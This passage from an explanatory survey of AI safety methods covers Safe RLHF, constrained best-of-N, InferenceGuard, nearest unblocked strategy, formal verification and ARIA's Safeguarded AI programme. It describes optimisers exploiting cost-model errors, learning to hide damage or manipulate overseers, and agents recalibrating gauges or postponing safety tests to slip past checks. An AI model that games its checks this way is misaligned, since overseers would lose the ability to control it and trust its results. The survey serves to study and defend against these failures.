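where $d$ is a safety margin. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. This avoids one weakness of the reactor's fixed penalty, which stopped working when the product's price tripled. Here a larger reward for harmful answers would raise their average cost, and $\lambda$ would rise in response.

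After three rounds of training, with new adversarial prompts added from the second round, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, which is still about one answer in 40. Crowdworkers labelled these answers, so the figure includes harmful answers that the cost model missed and is better evidence than a rate measured by another classifier. The cost models for the three rounds classified between 85% and 96% of test answers correctly.

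Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on the average cost could still allow individual answers with a high cost. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49 and the system meets its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its average limit. It develops a version that meets the limit with a chosen probability, but the limit still applies to an average of learned costs.

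In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) try to control rare, severe harms by comparing the whole distribution of a model's costs with a reference model's. If both models' answers are sorted from least to most costly, and at every position the new model's answer is no more costly than the reference model's, the new model's cost distribution is better in a strong sense called *first-order stochastic dominance*. The researchers report that their method produces less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, with competitive helpfulness.

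However, their training constraint is weaker than dominance. It adds up the improvements at the positions where the new model has a lower cost and ignores the positions where it has a higher cost. A model could therefore meet the constraint by greatly improving its ordinary answers, even if its worst answers became worse. Designers can reduce this risk by giving more weight to the highest-cost answers.

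### A fixed price for harm in best-of-N

The same group has also applied a cost limit to best-of-N, which doesn't require retraining the language model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) replace the proxy reward $r$ with $r-\lambda c$, where $c$ is the learned cost. They draw answers to a small set of calibration prompts and use binary search to find the $\lambda$ at which the estimated average cost falls to the limit. Binary search works because the average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases.

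For one small Llama model, calibration set $\lambda$ to 0.6. An answer whose cost is 5 points higher than another's then wins if its reward is more than 3 points higher. Chittepu and colleagues therefore call the method a soft constraint. The calibration also assumes an idealised policy that weights answers exponentially by score, which best-of-N only approximates. The approximation was good enough in their experiments. With a lower $\lambda$, average cost exceeded the limit, and a higher $\lambda$ made the answers less helpful than necessary.

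This method makes the optimiser search directly for errors in the cost model. If an answer has a true cost of 5 but a learned cost of −5, a filter would accept it and then ignore the cost. But this method, with $\lambda=0.6$, would also add 3 points to the answer's score because of the false low cost, so the answer would beat others with the same reward and a learned cost of zero.

The method's measured performance depends on the evaluator. When separate reward and cost models scored the results, best-of-N with the calibrated $\lambda$ gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods without retraining. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing $\lambda$ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models), and they conclude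 that both ratings reflect one general quality. That is plausible, but the reward and cost models they prefer as evaluators come from the Safe RLHF project, and the ones the method optimises were trained in much the same way. The two sets may well share errors, which would make the method look safer than it is.

### A safety budget for every answer

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for a limit on each answer. Their system, InferenceGuard, gives every answer a safety budget and reduces it as the text grows:

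1. The language model writes several possible continuations of the text so far.
2. A learned cost model charges each continuation for any harm it detects, and the system subtracts the charge from the remaining budget.
3. The system gives a very large penalty to any continuation that has used up its budget. A small network can also predict whether an unfinished answer will stay within it.
4. The system keeps the best continuations and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

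Because costs are never negative, harmless text can't offset an earlier harmful passage. Ji and colleagues prove that, with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy stays within the budget with probability one, as long as some policy can do so at a finite total cost. This puts a hard limit on the learned cost of each answer, which is much stricter than a limit on the average cost.

The practical system only approximates the optimal policy. It kept 91.04% of answers within the budget on a language model without safety training, and all of them on a model that Safe RLHF had already made safer. Both figures rely on the learned cost model to measure each answer's total cost. A harmful answer that this model classifies as harmless adds nothing to the total, so safety hacking can occur even at a 100% success rate. Ji and colleagues leave the study of deliberate attempts to get round a model's safety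 training for future work.

The theorems on constrained best-of-N also don't cover InferenceGuard's search method. Wachi and colleagues assume that the system draws all its answers independently and filters them once. InferenceGuard scores unfinished answers and extends the most promising ones, so its later candidates depend on the scores of earlier ones. Density ratios then multiply over the steps, as they do for a quantilizer that acts repeatedly. A system that keeps the better of two continuations at each of 20 steps generates 40 continuations, but can make a particular answer up to about a million times as probable. Wachi and colleagues expect that such a search may amplify a filter's mistakes more than independent draws do, though they haven't measured it.

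## Harms the limit does not name, and optimisers that search for them

A learned filter sometimes misses harms it was trained to catch. Even one that caught them all would pass any harm that nobody had thought to forbid. If the optimiser's objective is flawed, some of its highest-scoring plans may cause such harms, and an ordinary search will find those plans.

### Forbidding the best plan

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the hypothetical example of a system that programmers have built to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. The programmers give it more computing power, and its search finds a higher-scoring plan to give people heroin. They notice in time and add a penalty of 100 points for administering heroin. The system then plans to administer cocaine. They penalise every drug on the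 official schedule, and it plans to invent a new one. They ban forced drugging, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

Suppose heroin scores 100, cocaine 98, the new drug 97 and telling jokes 10. Penalising heroin moves cocaine to the top. Telling jokes becomes the best plan only when the programmers have penalised every other plan that scores above 10, and they can penalise only the plans they have thought of.

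The argument depends on three conditions:

- The system chooses plans by their results, so if it can't use one plan, it looks for another that leads to the same result.
- There are too many possible plans for anybody to describe every alternative to a forbidden one.
- The designers cannot state exactly what they value, so the objective gives high scores to some plans they would hate.

Tic-tac-toe does not meet the second condition. A designer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them is the centre under another name. Shields for finite-state systems rely on the same kind of exhaustive check.

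A patch can also appear to have worked when it hasn't. In Arbital's story, the system eventually goes back to taking out the rubbish. After the next upgrade, it can also alter people's brains so that they produce opiates themselves. By then it is capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it.

The evidence for this pattern is mostly anecdotal. Arbital gives the example of people who respond to a new law by finding something very similar that is still legal. In an online discussion of the problem, a commenter mentions Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when a rule change banned its strategy, it found a similar one that the new rules allowed.

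### One gauge against a list of actions

The reactor's trip forbids high pressure, whatever causes it. The optimiser may well find the nearest plan the trip allows, which runs at just under 11 bar, but a vessel rated for 12 bar can withstand that. The argument has little force here because the danger to the vessel depends on pressure, the same quantity that the trip measures.

Now suppose the engineers replace the trip with a list of forbidden actions. There are 20 ways to overpressurise the vessel, and the engineers think of each one with a probability of 95%, independently. The chance that their list is complete is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. With 100 ways, it is 0.6%. A plant that chose its actions at random would rarely take one missing from the list, but an optimiser whose objective rewards high pressure will take one as soon as its search finds it.

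Even a complete limit on pressure does not prevent other harms. An optimiser kept below 11 bar by the trip might run the reactor hotter and produce a toxic by-product. The engineers can add limits on temperature and emissions, but then they are writing a list again. A list of harms is usually much shorter than a list of the actions that could cause them, and chemical engineers have learned most of what belongs on theirs from decades of accidents. Developers of general-purpose assistants have no such history to learn from, and many of the harms an assistant could cause cannot be read off an instrument. Arbital gives the example of "poisonous", which people express in a single word even though the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated.

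Arbital concludes that designers should let the system use only kinds of plan that people have approved. A reactor with 50 tested recipes could work this way, but it would never discover a new one. A quantilizer is less strict because it limits how often it uses unusual plans without ruling them out.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

One commenter on Arbital's article thought that reasonable developers would never build an optimiser that maximises a score minus ad hoc penalties, because such designs look doomed. Developers do build milder versions, such as Safe RLHF, which subtracts a penalty learned from examples of harm.

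In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners add a patch that forbids it to break white vases. The robot then breaks a blue vase and a red one, and receives a new patch each time. Armstrong suggests that the robot should treat the patches as examples and infer that it shouldn't break any vases. He hopes that patches as varied as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" might even lead a system to infer "don't imprison small children", but he leaves open whether this is possible.

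The result depends on what else the patches have in common. Suppose every recorded breakage happened in daylight, on a weekday, in the living room, with the owner at home. A rule against breaking vases could include or omit each of these four conditions, so 16 rules fit the patches equally well. If the conditions are independent and each holds half the time, the narrowest rule forbids a sixteenth of the breakages that the broadest one forbids.

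A preference for simple rules would help, because the broadest of the 16 is also the simplest. A commenter on Armstrong's post argues that neural networks tend to have this preference. A reply points out that this preference backfires when the wrong rule is the simpler one. For example, if people give rewards by pressing a button, "reward comes from pressing the button" is simpler than any account of what the people want.

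Patches have a similar flaw. People write a patch only after they notice some damage, so the rule "don't let people see damage" is consistent with every patch. A robot that learned this rule would hide the broken vase. Armstrong also worries that the system might learn to manipulate the human.

To be safe, the robot could obey every rule that fits the patches. One such rule is "don't break anything", which would stop it from cracking an egg, so it would also need examples of permitted breakages.

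Safety classifiers partly test this idea. They learn from examples of harmful answers and recognise many harmful answers they have never seen, so some of the generalisation Armstrong hoped for happens. But they also wrongly accept some harmful answers, and a search for high-scoring answers can amplify these errors. Learning from patches therefore seems to make the list much longer without making it complete. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

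### Proving that a plan is safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to replace the list with a proof. Their approach has three components:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

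In the happiness example, the specification might forbid changing anyone's brain chemistry without consent. The verifier would then reject heroin, cocaine and the unknown drug alike, provided the world model predicts what each does. Plans are also forbidden by default, rather than allowed, because the system may act only on outputs that the verifier has approved. It can still use new plans if it can prove they are safe.

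The verifier can be simple. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so an untrusted AI system could do the searching. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any fixed, sound verifier will be unable to certify some sufficiently complex cases, however much computing time it has. In a system that refuses unproven plans, this limit rules out some good plans but doesn't let bad ones through.

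### A correct proof about the wrong reactor

The proof applies only to the world model. In a model where the reactor's gain is 2, a verifier can prove that a feed of 5 keeps the pressure at 10 bar. The proof is valid, but the real vessel still reaches 13 bar because its gain is higher than the model's.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification over $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

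$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

A controller that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year. To be 99% sure of a year without a violation, its designers need the chance of a violation at each step, $\varepsilon$, to be about one in 10 million. This must hold for the steps the optimiser chooses, so an estimate of $\varepsilon$ from ordinary operation may be far too low.

The paper proposes several precautions. The world model should include uncertainty, either as probabilities over many possible models or, where nobody knows the probabilities, as a set of possibilities that the verifier must check one by one. People are too complicated to model precisely, so the model can give a range of possible human actions, and the plan must be safe for all of them. A monitor should compare the model's predictions with what happens, and a trustworthy backup should take over if the predictions are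 wrong. Developers can approve the system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely.

These are the methods of robust control and safety filters, and they have the same drawbacks. Suppose a household robot carrying a hot pan needs 1.5 seconds to put it down safely, and its world model assumes that a person could move in any direction at 2 metres a second. The robot can't prove that carrying the pan is safe if anyone is within 3 metres, which rules out most kitchens. Assuming a narrower range of human behaviour would make the robot more useful, but the proof would no longer cover a child who runs in.

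The monitor may also miss some wrong models, because their predictions never fail. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that can represent only models that are wrong in some way. One example is a language model that cannot distinguish users' approval from accuracy. It flatters users, they approve, and the resulting data support its belief that flattery is correct. A monitor that compared predicted with actual approval might detect no error. The analysis concerns an agent's own beliefs, so it applies to a verifier only if the verifier's model has the same limitation.

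The specification can be wrong too. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable stand-in for harm may stop matching real harm under optimisation. One option they describe is a logical formula that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts. If the networks wrongly accepted a harmful outcome, a proof based on that formula would not rule it out.

### The case against guarantees about the physical world

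Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the most direct criticism. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing library and likes formal verification, but he argues that the three components only shift the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) compares the proposal with what engineers can prove today. The team behind the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, formally verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk. Biology is harder still. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20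 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes.

A reader's reply to Dickson's post says he attacks a stronger claim than the paper makes, because proving that a DNA synthesiser will refuse certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. This is a fair point about feasibility, but the proof would cover only the listed pathogens, so the machine might still make a harmful sequence that nobody had listed. The paper also describes a more ambitious version, in which a system verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set bound, and Dickson's objection does apply to that.

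Dalrymple and colleagues answer this kind of criticism in advance by arguing that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so that regulators and outsiders can challenge them. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan it approves, while an attacker needs only one plan whose results it can predict.

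*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but cautions that they remain hard to build.

### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed, has run since mid-2024. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

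ARIA stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann has since taken over as programme director and Dalrymple has become technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

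Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, dates from May 2026. The £18 million intended for training now goes to open-source tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. Ammann considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

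ARIA attributes these changes to fast AI progress and to politics, not to the critics' arguments. Still, the new focus avoids much of the difficulty the critics describe. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of its programming language, and engineers know both exactly, so a model of the program can be very accurate. There is also a precedent in an earlier American programme, which put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The verified parts withstood sustained attacks by test teams. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. This would protect the grid from intruders, but it would not show that an AI system's plan for running the grid was safe.

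### Agents that search for a high mark

Some alignment researchers object to any design in which one component searches for plans that another will rate highly. They call this *grader optimisation*. The search succeeds whenever the rating is high, whether or not the plan deserves it, and a more capable search finds more plans that the evaluator overrates. The two components therefore work against each other, and the designers have to rely on the evaluator to withstand the search.

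Suppose one builder wants the inspector's approval and another wants a house that lasts. Both do good work until they learn that the inspector never looks behind the plaster. Then the first saves money on the hidden wiring, and the second doesn't. The objectors would rather create the second kind of agent. It would still estimate how good its plans were, but it would have no reason to look for plans it overrated and would try to avoid them.

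One reply is that developers have to train the second builder too, using an evaluator that does not look behind the plaster either. They might end up with an agent that values something slightly different from a lasting house and pursues it just as hard. Another reply is that the optimizer's curse may still matter even if a realistic agent would compare only two or three plans. If training has taught the agent to produce plans that score well, much of the search has already taken place. Evaluators can improve along with the agent, or examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan, but the objectors doubt that this is enough when the agent knows how the evaluator works and is looking for its weaknesses.

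Neither side has shown that its kind of agent is easier to build. The objection does suggest that developers should use an outside check only to block plans. The optimiser then gains nothing from a better score on the check, although selection can still find plans that the check wrongly accepts, as it did in constrained best-of-N. If developers also reward the optimiser during training for passing the check, passing becomes part of its objective, and it may learn to produce such plans. Dalrymple and colleagues reduce the pressure to exploit the check by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which leaves no higher score to pursue.

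### When the optimiser can reach the check

The reactor's trip acts on the gauge's reading, which is the pressure minus any amount $b$ by which the gauge reads low. With the real gain of 2.6, the trip allows any feed $u$ that satisfies

$$2.6u - b < 11.$$

While $b$ is zero, the feed must stay below 4.23. If the optimiser can also recalibrate the gauge, it can choose $b$ too, and increasing $b$ allows more production. Once $b$ is slightly above 2 bar, the optimiser can run at a feed of 5 and a pressure of 13 bar without setting off the trip. It would choose this plan even without an objective to defeat the trip, because the plan with the wrong calibration has the highest predicted profit of all those that avoid a shutdown. This plan is also the nearest unblocked strategy, since it differs from the forbidden plan only in the gauge reading.

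An optimiser can also affect a check less directly. Suppose it plans the plant's maintenance and learns that testing the trip interrupts production. If it schedules the test every four years instead of every year, the trip's probability of failure on demand rises from about 1% to about 4%.

| Part of the protection | How an optimiser might affect it | What would keep it out of reach |
|---|---|---|
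| Gauge | Changes the calibration over the plant's network | Separate wiring and no remote settings |
| Trip point | Changes 11 bar to 14 in a configuration file | A physical key that staff hold |
| Shut-off valve | Uses a second feed line that the valve does not close | A trip that closes every line into the vessel |
| Testing | Postpones the tests | A schedule that the optimiser cannot edit |

Software agents raise the same problem. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes proofs about the interface through which an agent acts. These proofs hold whatever the agent is trying to do, but they require every external effect available to it to pass through that interface. If the agent can also write a file that another program later runs, the proofs remain valid but don't cover what that program does. The paper therefore recommends isolating the agent as well. The proofs also cover only properties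 that designers can define in terms of actions and system states, which would include a rule about who may receive an email but not one against misleading the recipient.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification for access controls and for the isolation of sensitive processes, partly because agents might exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on. It cautions that verification cannot remove every risk. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips, which the proofs assumed would work correctly. They propose sensors and processors that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering.

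Whether a check is outside the optimiser therefore depends on what the optimiser can do. A program that only outputs a feed rate cannot recalibrate a gauge or postpone a test. If the plant's owner replaces it with an AI agent that has a network login, an email account and the authority to order maintenance, the agent may be able to interfere with the trip, even though nobody has altered the trip itself.
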